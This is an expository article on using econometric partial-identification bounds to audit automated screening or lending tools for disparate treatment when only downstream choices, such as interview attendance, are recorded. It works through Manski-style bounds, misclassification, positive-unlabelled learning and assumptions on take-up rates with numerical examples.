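# Partial-identification bounds for auditing disparate treatment from downstream choices

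## Disparate treatment, unrecorded decisions and partial identification

Companies and public bodies use automated systems to decide whom to invite to an interview, approve for a loan or show an offer. An auditor checking whether such a system treats two groups of people differently would normally start from a list of its decisions. Sometimes, though, nobody logged the system's yes-or-no decision about each person (the hidden decision), and the auditor has only a record of a later act (the downstream choice), such as who came to the interview or took the loan. Partial identification is a branch of econometrics, the statistical theory that economists use to draw conclusions from data. It deals with cases like this one, where even unlimited records would not determine a quantity exactly but may still confine it to a range.

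### Treatment, impact and raw gaps

The terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" come from American employment law. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court described disparate treatment as an employer treating some people less favourably than others because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact concerns practices that are neutral on their face but fall more harshly on one group, and that business necessity cannot justify. For example, a rule that drivers must live within ten miles of the depot mentions no group but could exclude most members of one. An impact claim does not require proof of discriminatory motive. The Court called such proof "critical" to a treatment claim, but said that courts can sometimes infer motive from the difference in treatment alone.

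The distinction has recently become more important in the United States. On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department repealed the parts of its Title VI civil-rights regulations that created liability for disparate impact but kept the ban on disparate treatment, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The new rule still lets people use data on unequal outcomes to help prove intentional discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator for discrimination at work, has also put treatment ahead of impact in its enforcement plan, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported in June. An auditor who finds unequal outcomes will therefore probably have to connect them to unequal treatment before a federal agency takes much interest.

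Statisticians restate disparate treatment as a causal comparison. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. If changing only the word "white" in the report to "Black" would change the prosecutor's decision, perceived race caused the difference. The comparison concerns *perceived* race because experimenters can't change a person's race, but they can easily change what a decider reads, as researchers have done with the names on job applications.

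Let $D_i(A)$ be the decision about person $i$ if the decider takes them to be in group A, and $D_i(B)$ the decision about the same person, with the same file, if the decider takes them to be in group B. Disparate treatment of person $i$ means that $D_i(A) \neq D_i(B)$. This definition doesn't require a motive, so software can meet it, and a lawyer who needs to show intent will need further evidence.

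In *Teamsters*, the government did not rely on a raw gap in rates alone, although the gap was large. In 1971 the company had 6,472 employees, of whom 5 percent were Black and 4 percent had Spanish surnames. Among its 1,828 line drivers, who hauled freight over long distances for better pay, the shares were 0.4 and 0.3 percent, or thirteen people in total. The government also presented testimony about more than 40 specific incidents, and the trial court found that the company had ignored requests from qualified minority applicants or misled them about openings. The U.S. Supreme Court added in a footnote that not all employees, or even all drivers, would necessarily prefer to be line drivers. Both details matter for audits of hidden decisions, because an ignored request is a refusal that may leave no record, and a person may be absent from a job either because the employer refused them or because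 they never wanted it.

### What more data cannot fix

Data can fail to settle a question because of sampling error or a failure of identification. Sampling error arises when the auditor has seen only some of the people, so the answer depends on who happened to be sampled. A failure of identification would remain even if the auditor had seen everybody. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the formal distinction to the econometrician Koopmans, who proposed in 1949 to reason as if one knew the exact distribution of everything observable. Whatever remains undetermined even then is an identification problem.

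An ordinary survey has both troubles. Suppose that a polling firm picks 1,000 people at random and asks whether they own a bicycle. Of these, 800 reply and 200 do not, so non-response is 20 percent. Among the 800 who reply, 480 (60 percent) say yes. Sampling error puts a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way around that 60 percent. But the firm wants the share of owners in the whole population, and for this it needs the answers of people who gave none. The law of total probability lays the difficulty out. Write $y = 1$ for a bicycle owner and $z = 1$ for someone who replies:

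$$P(y=1) = P(y=1 \mid z=1)\,P(z=1) + P(y=1 \mid z=0)\,P(z=0)$$

The survey gives three of the four numbers on the right: $0.60 \times 0.80 + \;?\; \times 0.20$. The question mark is the share of owners among the people who did not answer, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The population share is therefore between 48 percent, if none of them owns a bicycle, and 68 percent, if all of them do.

These two figures are worst-case bounds, because they come from filling in the missing answers with the most extreme possibilities. They are also sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data, so nobody can narrow the range without assuming something more. The range is 20 points wide because 20 percent of people did not reply. If the firm surveyed 100,000 people and got the same response rate and the same mix of replies, the margin of sampling error would fall to about a third of a point,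 but the range would still be 48 to 68 percent. The firm still could not conclude that most people own a bicycle, and without further assumptions it could narrow the range only by persuading more people to answer.

Most published surveys report something like the 60 percent anyway, on the assumption that people who didn't reply resemble those who did, sometimes after adjusting for known characteristics such as age. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". According to *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), survey designers usually build a version of it into their weights, although it is implausible for people who decline a voluntary survey. The assumption may be right in a given case, but the replies alone cannot show whether it is.

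### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski gave this reasoning its general form in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989). He considered any study that draws people at random but observes the outcome for only some of them, and showed that limits on the outcome's possible values also yield limits on its average. The method suits yes-or-no decisions well because their outcomes always have such limits, 0 and 1.

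Manski (1988), the working paper behind the article, applied the bound to a study of homelessness. Investigators interviewed a random sample of homeless people in Minneapolis in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later to learn how many had found a home. Of 106 men, they located 64, and 21 of those had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had found a home, the rate for men was 21 out of 106, or 20 percent. If all of them had, it was 63 out of 106, or 59 percent. Of 31 women, they located 14, and 3 of those had a home, so the rate for women was between 10 and 65 percent. Manski warned against reading much into such small samples, but pointed out that both ranges rule out many possible rates without assuming anything about why people had disappeared.

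An audit has to compare groups, and the range of possible differences between two groups is as wide as their individual ranges added together. The lowest possible difference is the first group's lower bound minus the second group's upper bound, and the highest is the first group's upper bound minus the second group's lower bound. Among the people whom the Minneapolis investigators located, 33 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women had found a home, a gap of 12 points in favour of men. The worst-case bounds for the same counts run from 45 points in favour of women to 50 points in favour of men.

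A second paper, *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1989; published as a journal article in 1990), extended the idea to causal effects. We never observe how a patient who has surgery would have done on drugs alone, so that outcome is missing in much the same way as a refused survey answer. With two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, the average effect of choosing one over the other could lie anywhere from −1 to +1. The data cut that range exactly in half. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) shows that the remaining half always contains zero, so data without assumptions cannot establish whether a treatment helps or harms. Disparate treatment is a causal effect, with perceived group in place of the treatment, so the same limit applies even when every decision is recorded.

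Bounds of this sort appeared only occasionally before 1989. The forerunners Manski lists include Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 bounded the slope of a regression line when one variable contains measurement error, and the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey, who in 1954 suggested a conservative treatment of survey non-response similar to the bicycle example. Cochran later backed away from it because he thought the resulting figures were too large to be useful. According to the 1988 working paper, such bounds were neglected because economists who studied missing outcomes mostly studied the logarithm of wages, which has no obvious ceiling, and without a ceiling there is no upper bound on the average.

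The main complaint about reporting a range is still Cochran's, and it is fair. People commission studies to get answers, and "between 48 and 68 percent" is a poor answer. Manski replies with what he named the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that the more an analyst assumes to reach a conclusion, the less believable the conclusion is. An analyst can always get a single number by assuming enough, but the number then deserves no more belief than the assumptions do. Weak assumptions also make it easier for people who disagree to accept the same result. A company and its critics may never agree on whether the applicants missing from the data resemble those who remain, but both can accept a range that assumes neither answer.

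Analysts can narrow the worst-case range by adding assumptions. Molinari describes the usual practice, in which they first work out what the data establish alone, then add assumptions step by step and report how much each one narrows the range. A reader who rejects the third assumption can still use the range obtained under the first two.

### Decisions, outcomes and group labels

In the Minneapolis study, the missing item was an outcome. Research on algorithms deals with a closely related problem called selective labels. A bank records every approval and refusal, but it learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Nobody can observe how the refused applicants would have behaved, which matters to an auditor who asks whether the bank refused good borrowers from one group more often than from another.

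A missing group label is a different problem. The bank may have complete records of decisions and repayments but none of anyone's race, perhaps because it never asked. An auditor then has to infer race from names or addresses, and errors in that inference distort the comparison.

When a decision is unrecorded, the file shows each person's group and what happened later, but not what the system decided in between. Some people may be missing from the data too. Gaebler and colleagues note that people whom the police considered arresting and then let go may appear in no administrative record at all. An applicant pool is easier to audit because everyone who applied stays in the file.

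### A screening tool with no log of invitations

Suppose an employer receives applications from two groups, A and B. A screening tool reads each application and decides whether to invite the applicant to an interview. The employer records who attends an interview but not who was invited. According to the log, 30 percent of applicants in group A and 18 percent of those in group B attended an interview. Both groups are large enough that sampling error hardly matters.

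| Term | Meaning in the example | On file? |
|---|---|---|
| Group ($G$) | A or B | Yes |
| Hidden decision ($D$) | 1 if the tool invites the applicant, 0 if not | No |
| Downstream choice ($Y$) | 1 if the applicant attends an interview, 0 if not | Yes |
| Decision rate | Share of a group's applicants whom the tool invites | No |
| Take-up rate | Share of a group's invited applicants who attend | No |
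| Choice rate | Share of all a group's applicants who attend | Yes: 30 percent in A, 18 percent in B |

The auditor wants the decision gap, meaning group A's decision rate minus group B's. What connects it to the log is an identity that holds within each group:

$$\underbrace{P(Y=1 \mid G)}_{\text{choice rate}} = \underbrace{P(D=1 \mid G)}_{\text{decision rate}} \times \underbrace{P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G)}_{\text{take-up rate}}$$

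It holds because the invitation is a gatekeeping decision, so nobody attends an interview without one. (If the tool merely advised a recruiter who could invite anyone, some people would attend despite a "no", and the product would leave them out.) Attendance therefore proves that an applicant was invited, but absence doesn't show whether they were, since an invited applicant may have stayed at home. The decisions for applicants who did not attend are unknown, like the answers of the silent 200 in the bicycle survey.

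The log gives the left-hand side of the identity but neither factor on the right. Group A's 30 percent could arise if the tool invites 60 percent of the group's applicants and half of those invited attend. Group B's 18 percent could then arise if the tool invites 36 percent of its applicants and half of those invited attend, which makes the decision gap 24 points. It could also arise if the tool invites 60 percent of group B and 30 percent of those invited attend, which makes the decision gap zero. Even a log of ten million applicants with the same two percentages would fit both explanations.

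## What downstream choices show without further assumptions

The employer's log is consistent with a decision gap of 24 points, a gap of zero, and many gaps of other sizes. To find them all, the auditor can split each group into applicants who attended an interview and those who did not.

### Bounds for a gatekeeping decision

Write $d_A$ and $d_B$ for the two decision rates and $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the two choice rates, here 0.30 and 0.18. By the law of total probability, group A's decision rate is

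$$d_A = 1 \times y_A + \;?\; \times (1 - y_A)$$

The 1 is the share of attenders whom the tool invited, and the question mark is the share of absentees whom it invited, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If it is 0, the tool invited only the people who came, and $d_A$ equals $y_A$. If it is 1, the tool invited everyone and 70 percent of them stayed away. The same reasoning holds for group B, so

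$$y_A \le d_A \le 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_B \le d_B \le 1$$

The tool invited between 30 and 100 percent of group A and between 18 and 100 percent of group B. The range for the gap follows from these two ranges in the same way as for the Minneapolis men and women:

$$y_A - 1 \;\le\; d_A - d_B \;\le\; 1 - y_B$$

For the running example, this gives bounds of −0.70 to 0.82. The tool may have favoured group B by as much as 70 percentage points or group A by as much as 82.

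These bounds are sharp. For any decision rate $d_A$ between 0.30 and 1, a take-up rate of $0.30/d_A$ produces 30 percent attendance in group A, and this take-up rate is possible because it also lies between 0.30 and 1. The same argument works for group B. Nothing in the log ties one group's invitations to the other's, so any permitted rate for A can go with any permitted rate for B, and every gap between −0.70 and 0.82 fits the records.

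The range contains zero for any data, because a choice rate cannot exceed 1, so $y_A - 1$ is never positive and $1 - y_B$ is never negative. The tool could have invited both groups at the same rate, provided that rate was at least as high as the larger of the two choice rates. Different take-up would then account for the whole difference in attendance.

This holds even when the log seems to show strong disparate treatment. Suppose 90 percent of group A attended and only 1 percent of group B. The bounds are −0.10 to 0.99. The tool might have invited 90 percent of each group, and nearly everyone invited from group B might have stayed home. Hardly anyone would believe this, probably rightly, but their doubt would rest on an assumption about how often invited people attend, and the log contains no evidence on that.

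The auditor can learn something about the gap's direction only if every applicant in group A attended. The lower bound is then zero, so the auditor can rule out a gap against group A but still can't show that there is one against group B.

Missing data don't always have this effect. Suppose a survey reaches 95 percent of the people in each of two towns, and 80 percent of those who answer own a bicycle in one town and 40 percent in the other. The worst-case ranges are 76 to 81 percent and 38 to 43 percent. They do not overlap, so the towns differ whatever the missing people would have answered. The survey can establish this because some people answered "no", and each "no" lowers the upper bound. The interview log contains no confirmed refusals, so both upper bounds stay at 100 percent and the ranges always overlap. The selective-labels problem is also easier in this respect. In the set-up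 of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an indicator records whether the outcome was observed, so an analyst can tell a missing outcome from a zero.

Comparing applicants with similar qualifications doesn't rule out equal decision rates either, because the same argument applies within each band of qualifications. Among applicants with a degree, for example, each group's decision rate lies between its choice rate and 1. The range of possible differences between the groups' decision rates therefore includes zero in every band, and so does the range for any average of those differences across bands. Using ratios instead of differences doesn't help, because group A's decision rate could be anything from 0.30 to about 5.6 times group B's, and that range includes 1, which means equal rates.

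### Three worlds with the same log

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, so 300 people from group A and 180 from group B attend. The following three scenarios would all produce that log.

| | Equal invitation rates | Full take-up | Everyone in B invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: invited | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Group A: take-up rate | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| **Group A: attended** | **300** | **300** | **300** |
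| Group B: invited | 500 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Group B: take-up rate | 36% | 100% | 18% |
| **Group B: attended** | **180** | **180** | **180** |
| Decision gap | None | 12 points against B | 70 points against A |

Only the rows in bold are on file. Molinari calls possibilities like these "observationally equivalent", meaning that they generate the same distribution of everything the analyst can observe.

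The employer should respond differently in each case. If the tool invites both groups at equal rates, its decisions show no gap, and the employer should ask why invited people in group B attend less often. Perhaps the interviews are at awkward hours or far from where they live. If everyone invited attends, the employer should examine how the tool scores group B. If the tool invites everyone in group B, it disadvantages group A, even though members of group A attend more often. An employer who adjusted the tool in favour of group B because of the raw attendance gap alone would make that disadvantage worse.

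### Attendance as a faulty record of the invitation

The auditor can also treat attendance as a faulty record of the invitation. Suppose the auditor reads "attended" as "invited" and "did not attend" as "not invited". A false positive would be someone the tool refused but the auditor counts as invited, and a false negative would be someone the tool invited but the auditor counts as refused. A gatekeeping decision makes the error one-sided, because it rules out false positives but puts no limit on false negatives.

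Econometricians have studied similar faulty records for decades. Horowitz and Manski considered a sample in which some observations may be wrong and nothing marks which ones (*Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, 1992; later published in *Econometrica* as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, 1995). If the analyst knows nothing about how common the errors are, the observed distribution puts no restriction on the true one. If the analyst knows that at most a share $\lambda$ of observations are wrong, the true rate of a yes-or-no variable must lie within $\lambda$ of the observed rate. For example, if the observed rate is 30 percent and at most 10 percent of observations are wrong, the true rate is between 20 and 40 percent.

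One-sided error removes the lower half of that range, leaving 30 to 40 percent. The absence of false positives therefore sets the lower bound, and a useful upper bound would require a cap on false negatives. Molinari derived sharp bounds in 2008 for misclassified outcomes under various assumptions about the amount and kind of misclassification. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) suggests that caps on misreporting might come from earlier studies or from administrative data on other samples, and shows that lower caps give tighter bounds.

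An auditor should be careful about borrowing a cap from this literature, though. Horowitz and Manski quote a robust statistics textbook's suggestion that 1 to 10 percent of routine data contain gross errors. That figure concerns mistakes in the data. When an invited applicant stays home and a clerk records the absence, neither has made a mistake, so there is no reason to expect such cases to be rare. In the world with equal invitation rates, attendance differs from the tool's decision for 20 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B.

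A survey example shows how much the direction of error matters. *Skip Sequencing* (Manski and Molinari 2008) examines questionnaires that ask a narrow question only of people who give a certain answer to a broader one. In 1990 the National Longitudinal Survey of Older Men asked 2,092 respondents whether they ever needed help with personal care. Only the 192 who said yes were then asked about help with bathing or showering. The structure resembles the interview example, since someone who needs no help with personal care needs none with bathing.

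About 7.3 percent of respondents reported needing help with bathing. If up to a quarter of respondents answered at least one of the two questions wrongly, in either direction, the true share is between 0 and 32.3 percent. The lower bound is 0 because every "yes" about bathing could be an error. If respondents sometimes concealed a need for help but never invented one, the lower bound would be 7.3 percent.

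Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020) show in *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* that the same floor holds for one-sided errors in general, so the true rate is at least the recorded rate. They can lower the ceiling below 100 percent only with an additional variable that is related to the hidden quantity but does not affect the recording errors. In the interview example, this variable would affect who gets invited but not whether an invited person comes. The auditor would have to justify it from knowledge of the hiring process.

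### Learning from positive and unlabelled cases

Machine-learning researchers call the same kind of data positive and unlabelled data. Every labelled case is a true positive, and an unlabelled case may be positive or negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives online advertising as an example. A click shows that an ad interested someone, but people ignore many ads that would have interested them. Medical records are similar because they list diagnosed diseases but seldom list the diseases a patient does not have.

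In this literature's terms, an invited applicant is a positive case, and attendance is the label. The decision rate is the class prior, the share of positive cases in the population. The take-up rate is the label frequency, the share of positive cases with a label. Bekker and Davis explain that nobody can recover the class prior from such data without added assumptions, because a lack of labels could result from either few positive cases or a low label frequency.

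The simplest approach is to treat every unlabelled case as negative. Bekker and Davis note that this assumption is obviously false, but that people often make it so they can apply standard methods. An auditor who reports the 12-point attendance gap as the decision gap makes a similar assumption, because treating every absentee as someone the tool refused amounts to assuming full take-up.

Most methods in the field make a less crude assumption, that the labelled cases are a random draw from all the positive ones. In an audit, this would mean that people who accept invitations resemble those who decline. That might be true, but it does not determine how many people declined. The assumption holds if a tool invites 500 people and a random 300 attend, and also if it invites 300 people and all of them attend. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) reports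 that most existing work assumes such a random draw, a known class prior, or both. An auditor who knew the class prior would already know the decision rate and would not need the method.

*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) comes closest to the auditor's problem because it compares groups. One of its applications is intimate partner violence. By an estimate it cites, doctors diagnose only about a quarter of true cases, and that share varies across racial groups. Comparing raw diagnosis rates can therefore mislead in the same way as comparing raw attendance.

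Their method doesn't try to find each group's true rate. It aims at the ratio between groups, and it needs three assumptions. Doctors never record a case that isn't there. Within a group, every true case has the same chance of diagnosis. And patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whichever group they belong to. Write $x$ for a patient's symptoms, $g$ for the group and $c_g$ for the chance of diagnosis in that group. Then

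$$P(\text{diagnosed} \mid x, g) = P(\text{condition} \mid x) \times c_g$$

The data determine only the product on the right, since doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. But any such rescaling changes both groups' estimated rates by the same factor, so it cancels when one rate is divided by the other.

This is a good solution for a disease, but for a hidden decision the third assumption would mean that applicants with the same qualifications have the same chance of an invitation in both groups, so an auditor looking for disparate treatment would be assuming that there is none.

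In the running example, suppose that the two groups have the same mix of qualifications, that everyone invited attends, and that the tool randomly rejects 40 percent of the group B applications it would have accepted from group A. Attendance in group B is then 60 percent of attendance in group A at every level of qualification, so the overall rates are 18 percent for group B and 30 percent for group A. Shanmugam and Pierson's method would wrongly attribute the whole difference to $c_g$, as lower take-up in group B, and report equal invitation rates. Their suggested checks of the model's fit would not detect the error, because the model fits these records perfectly.

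Shanmugam and Pierson tested what happens when their third assumption fails. In simulations where the group with the higher prevalence was also more likely to have the condition given the same symptoms, the method underestimated the disparity, so its estimate was still a lower bound. To use that result, an auditor would have to assume that any unequal treatment favours the group with the higher overall invitation rate. This is often plausible, but it is an assumption about the unequal treatment that the audit is investigating.

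### Advisory decisions

So far the tool has controlled the gate. If it only advises a recruiter, the hidden decision is a recommendation, and attendance no longer proves that the decision was favourable. The 1 in the first equation then becomes a second unknown:

$$d_A = \;?\; \times y_A + \;?\; \times (1 - y_A)$$

Each value marked with a question mark can be anything from 0 to 1, so $d_A$ and $d_B$ can be too. The decision gap therefore lies between −1 and 1, the same range an auditor would have without any data.

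Attendance rates alone cannot rule out any gap between the groups' recommendation rates. If the recruiter never opened the tool's recommendations, attendance would be 30 and 18 percent even if the tool had recommended everyone in group B and nobody in group A, or the reverse. Finkelstein and colleagues make the general point that without some assumption about how a record relates to the hidden variable, we can learn nothing from the record about that variable's distribution.

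Recruiters presumably do read recommendations, and the log would become informative again if the auditor assumed a limit on how often recruiters depart from them. The auditor would need evidence for that added assumption.

Many real systems probably fall between a strict gate and mere advice. A hiring manager may occasionally interview an applicant whom the tool rejected, and each such case lowers the floor by one person. If 5 percent of group A's applicants attended an interview after the tool rejected them, the tool approved at least 25 percent of the group, not 30. So the auditor should find out how people reach an interview before relying on the floor. A booking page that works only with a code from the tool is good evidence of a strict gate, much better than a company policy that managers should follow the tool.

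### Uses of the floor

When the gate is real, so that only invited people can attend, one attender from group B in the log proves that the tool invited somebody from that group, which refutes a charge of total exclusion. In *Teamsters*, the thirteen line drivers who were Black or had Spanish surnames proved that the company had given the job to at least thirteen such people, but did not show how many others it had turned away. If nobody from group B had attended, the floor on invitations to the group would be zero, and the auditor could not tell whether the tool had refused everyone or everyone had declined.

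If 180 of 1,000 applicants from group B attended, the tool invited at least 180 of them, so the floor on the group's invitation rate is 18%. This floor has no sampling error for the applicants in the file. It has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way only if the auditor treats those 1,000 as a random sample from a larger pool.

An auditor can use these numbers to check a vendor's claims. If the vendor says that the tool invites 15 percent of each group, the claim must be false, because attendance in both groups is higher than that. A claim of 25 percent is compatible with group B's attendance but not with group A's. If the vendor says only that the two rates are equal, the auditor cannot refute the claim from this log, because any common rate of 30 percent or more fits it.

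## Assumptions that let the bounds establish a gap

To establish a gap against group B, the auditor needs an upper limit on how many group B applicants the tool invited. The interview log doesn't contain this limit, so the auditor has to assume something about how often invited people attend or, if the tool only advises, how often recruiters follow its advice. An assumption that these rates are high can't be disproved from the log, because rates of 100% in both groups would fit any attendance figures, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

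### Floors on take-up

Suppose that in each group at least a share $f$ of the people the tool invites attend. A group's decision rate is its choice rate divided by its take-up rate, so it can be at most the choice rate divided by $f$ (or 1, if that is smaller). The bounds on the gap become

$$y_A - \frac{y_B}{f} \;\le\; d_A - d_B \;\le\; \frac{y_A}{f} - y_B$$

With a floor of 0.5, the tool invited between 30 and 60 percent of group A and between 18 and 36 percent of group B. The gap is between −0.06 and 0.42, so the auditor still can't tell which group the tool favoured. With a floor of 0.7, the tool invited at most 25.7 percent of group B and the gap is between 0.04 and 0.25, so the tool must have invited group A more often.

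The lower bound is above zero when $y_B / y_A$ is below $f$. This ratio is 0.6 in the example and about 0.011 in the extreme log, where 90 percent of group A and 1 percent of group B attended. For the extreme log, assuming that at least 2 percent of the people invited from group B attended is enough to establish a gap in invitations.

Only group B's floor affects the lower bound. In the worst case for the auditor, everyone invited from group A attends and group B's take-up is as low as the assumption allows, so the auditor needs evidence on group B's take-up. This might come from old invitation emails, a calendar system, or a log that somebody kept for a few months. An average across both groups isn't enough. If the tool invites 500 people from each group, for example, overall take-up is 48 percent but group B's is 36 percent.

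When several steps separate the decision from the record, the floors for each step multiply, and each floor has to hold among the people who completed the previous step. An invited person might have to open the message, book a slot and turn up. If at least 90 percent of people complete each step, the combined floor is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, and the bounds in the example still establish a gap. At 80 percent per step, the combined floor is 0.51 and the bounds no longer establish a gap. To keep the combined floor above 0.6, the floor at each step has to exceed about 77.5 percent with two steps, 84 percent with three and 88 percent with four.

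The floor can be much lower when another person makes a decision between the screening tool and the recorded outcome. If the employer records only who was hired, and interviewers hire a quarter of the people they meet from group B, the floor is at most 0.25. The bounds would then show nothing about the screening tool unless group B's hiring rate were less than a quarter of group A's.

### Caps on the difference in take-up

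For some choices a floor is useless. If 2 percent of the people who see a job advertisement click on it, no honest floor can be higher than 0.02. The auditor may still be willing to say that the two groups don't differ very much in how often they click. Write $t_A$ and $t_B$ for the take-up rates and suppose that $t_A$ is at most $r$ times $t_B$. Then

$$\frac{d_A}{d_B} = \frac{y_A / y_B}{t_A / t_B} \;\ge\; \frac{y_A / y_B}{r}$$

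In the running example $y_A / y_B$ is 1.67, so any cap below 1.67 establishes a gap. A cap below 1.33 establishes that group B's decision rate is less than four-fifths of group A's, the threshold that US federal guidelines adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for adverse impact in hiring. With a cap of $r = 1.25$, the lower bound on the gap, $y_A - r\,y_B$, is 7.5 percentage points.

The cap is a weaker assumption than the floor. Group A's take-up can't exceed 100 percent, so a floor of 0.6 for group B implies a cap of 1.67, but a cap doesn't imply any floor. The cap alone leaves the upper bound at 82 points, because the tool could have invited everyone in group A, of whom 30 percent came, and 18 percent of group B, all of whom came. The auditor can lower the upper bound by adding a floor and a cap in the other direction.

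| Assumption | Bounds on the decision gap, in points |
|---|---|
| None beyond a strict gate | −70 to 82 |
| Take-up at least 50% in both groups | −6 to 42 |
| Take-up at least 70% in both groups | 4 to 25 |
| A's take-up at most 1.25 times B's | 7.5 to 82 |
| Neither group's take-up more than 1.25 times the other's, and both at least 50% | 7.5 to 31 |
| Equal take-up | 12 to 40 |

Assuming equal take-up fixes the ratio of the two decision rates at 0.6, but the gap between them can still only be bounded within a range because the common take-up rate is unknown.

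An auditor would have to assume a ratio like $t_A/t_B$, but medical researchers have tried to estimate one from data. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson, 2024) presents the final version of a method for comparing the true rates of an under-diagnosed condition in two groups. The method also estimates how much likelier doctors are to diagnose a true case in one group than in the other. In the preprint, Shanmugam and Pierson tested it on real hospital records with simulated diseases. It recovered the ratio of true rates more consistently than existing methods, some of which gave more than four times the right answer. Among women admitted to hospital from an emergency department, it estimated that intimate partner violence was about twice as common in unmarried patients, in line with earlier research.

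An auditor looking for disparate treatment can't use this estimate, since the method assumes there is none, but a poor fit can still be a warning sign. If a tool penalises only the less qualified applicants in group B, the ratio of attendance rates will vary with qualifications. The method allows only a constant ratio, so it will fit those records badly. Take-up that varies with qualifications would produce the same bad fit, though, so the auditor couldn't tell from the fit alone which was the cause.

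### Agreement with an advisory tool

Take-up floors are not enough if a recruiter can ignore the tool. The auditor can instead assume that recommendation and attendance agree for at least a share $a$ of each group's applicants. Agreement covers both people whom the tool recommended and who came, and people whom it didn't recommend and who didn't come. Horowitz and Manski's limit on faulty records then applies to each group, with $1-a$ as the largest share of errors:

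$$(y_A - y_B) - 2(1-a) \;\le\; d_A - d_B \;\le\; (y_A - y_B) + 2(1-a)$$

If agreement is 90 percent in both groups, the gap is between −8 and 32 points. If it is 97 percent, the gap is between 6 and 18 points. The 12-point difference in attendance establishes a gap only if the two groups' rates of disagreement add up to less than 12 percent, as they do when agreement exceeds 94 percent in both groups.

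This assumption is demanding, because a recommended applicant who stays at home counts as a disagreement even if the recruiter followed the tool. A high rate of agreement may also mean little. If the tool recommended nobody in group B, its recommendations would still agree with attendance for the 82 percent of the group who didn't attend. An auditor would do better with a record closer to the recommendation, such as the recruiter's own list of people to call, because only the recruiter's departures from the tool would then count as disagreements.

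A mostly strict gate is a weaker assumption, but even a few exceptions matter. If interviews with rejected applicants reduce the lower bound on group A's approval rate from 30 to 25 percent, assuming take-up of at least 70 percent no longer establishes a gap, because the tool may have approved up to 25.7 percent of group B.

### Offers that nobody recorded

Economists face a similar problem when they know what people chose but not what they could choose from. Data from a 2002 experiment on Head Start, a free American preschool programme for disadvantaged families, closely parallel the interview log because they record enrolments but not offers. Researchers randomly picked some applicants to certain Head Start centres and guaranteed them a place. Kamat (2017), in *Identifying the Effects of a Program Offer*, reports that 82.5 percent of these children enrolled. So did 14 percent of the control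 group, whose families must have had offers from centres outside the study.

The experiment limits how many hidden offers there could have been. Because children were randomly assigned to the two groups, about 82.5 percent of the control children would have enrolled if they had an offer. Of these, only the 14 percent who did enrol had one. Any other hidden offers must have gone to the 17.5 percent who would have said no. Between 14 and 31.5 percent of the control group therefore had an offer, whereas enrolment alone would have allowed anything from 14 to 100 percent.

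This reasoning carries over to a decision gap. An employer could invite a random sample of group B whatever the tool decided, and measure the share $w_B$ who attend. Then

$$y_B \;\le\; d_B \;\le\; y_B + (1 - w_B)$$

provided that people respond to these invitations as they do to the tool's. In the running example, the upper limit drops below group A's 30 percent if $w_B$ is above 88 percent. At Head Start's 82.5 percent it would be 35.5 percent, and the auditor still couldn't tell which group the tool favoured.

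Putting 82.5 percent into the floor formula would give a much lower limit, 21.8 percent, and establish a gap. But that also assumes the people the tool picks are at least as likely to attend as applicants in general. They may be more likely to attend because the job suits them, or less likely because they have better offers elsewhere.

Kamat's results suggest that take-up depends on the alternatives people have. Between 57.5 and 82.2 percent of children who also had an offer from another preschool would take up a Head Start offer, compared with 82.8 to 100 percent of children without one. These ranges assume that parents who prefer Head Start to home care would also prefer another preschool to home care, and vice versa. The take-up ratio could therefore be as high as 1.74, slightly more than the 1.67 that would explain the whole difference in interview attendance. An auditor who wants to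 defend a cap should therefore find out whether one group has many more alternatives than the other.

In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021), Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues studied 111,890 American households that bought collision insurance for a car and chose one of five deductibles, the amount a customer pays towards a claim. The data didn't show which deductibles each household had seen or considered, so the researchers assumed only that every household had at least three to choose from. At most two options can then be missing, so each household must have chosen one of its three favourites. This limits the preferences that could have produced the observed choices.

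The number of households that chose a $200 deductible suggested that many had chosen from incomplete menus. For every household, moving from a $100 deductible to $200 saved as much on the premium as moving from $200 to $250, although the second move added only half as much to the cost of a claim. Almost nobody choosing from the full menu should therefore have chosen $200, but 15.2 percent of households did, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. Under the study's model of attitudes to risk, at least 76 percent of households must have chosen from an incomplete menu.

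The method doesn't work for invitations. An applicant whom the tool refused has only one option, staying at home, and Barseghyan and colleagues note that their model has no empirical content when the minimum number of options is one. Requiring at least two options would mean assuming that the tool invited everybody. A known cap on the share of people with a single option restores some empirical content, but here it caps refusals and so gives a lower bound on the decision rate, while establishing a gap against group B requires an upper bound.

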